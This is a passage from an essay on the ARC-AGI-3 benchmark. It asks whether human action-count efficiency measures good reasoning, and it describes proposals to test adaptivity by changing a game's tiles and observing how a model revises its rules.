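A proper study would test several dozen models in one harness while their scores are still well spread, and check whether ARC-AGI-3 improves predictions of later performance beyond what a general index already provides. The leading models' scores rose from the floor to the ceiling so quickly that researchers had few chances to run such a study with them. Smaller models, most of which still score below 10%, may provide another chance as they improve.

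### Is human efficiency the right standard?

A score might predict other results without showing good reasoning. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, argue that researchers should not define good reasoning as human-like efficiency. If a person and a model both finish a level in 20 actions, they may still have learned different rules, and the equal counts don't show whether either would revise its rule if the evidence changed.

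They want evidence of adaptivity, which they divide into two kinds. Across-task adaptivity is the ability to reuse or recombine an idea in a new problem. Within-task adaptivity is the ability to revise a theory when new evidence contradicts it. A system may have only one of these. It might carry a useful idea from puzzle to puzzle but keep using it after it stops working, or respond well to feedback but retain nothing for the next problem.

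To test for these, Kim and Kim propose deliberately changing something and observing how the system responds, with its computing budget fixed. In ARC's game ls20, for example, the player alters a symbol and delivers it. A researcher could recolour the tile that alters the symbol without changing what the tile does. A player who had learned the rule should need hardly any extra actions. The researcher could then keep the tile's appearance and change its effect. A good player should notice after one use, drop the part of the plan that relied on the old effect, and keep the rest.

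A system's behaviour should change when something relevant changes and stay stable otherwise. The change should also affect the right part of the plan and recur in similar cases. Without these conditions, a system that reaches the right answer by making many varied attempts could be mistaken for one that uses evidence to learn from its mistakes.

Some experiments already work this way. Beger and colleagues changed only the symbols in ARC puzzles, and GPT-5.2 scored lower, showing a dependence on the symbols that its accuracy on the ordinary puzzles had not revealed. Zeng and colleagues removed Schema's check during play, which is a similar test of revision within a task. The score fell, which suggests that part of the apparent ability to revise a theory came from the harness.

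The action count is more informative than this criticism might suggest. Each blind attempt in the real game adds to the count, and later levels often change or extend the rules, so a player that cannot revise its ideas will usually waste moves. But the count alone is not enough to tell whether the moves were wasted because of that failure or because of clumsy planning.

Human efficiency can also be the wrong target for a careful system. Suppose a player suspects a move will destroy a piece it needs, and first uses five actions to test the move on a spare piece. If the suspicion was wrong, ARC-AGI-3 gives that player a lower score than one who made the move without checking. In a hospital or a power station, most people would prefer the player who checked. ARC Prize can fairly reply that it uses human action counts to measure a gap and has never offered them as a theory of good reasoning.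 This means that a system that closes the gap has matched people in how much experience it needs, but may still treat evidence differently.
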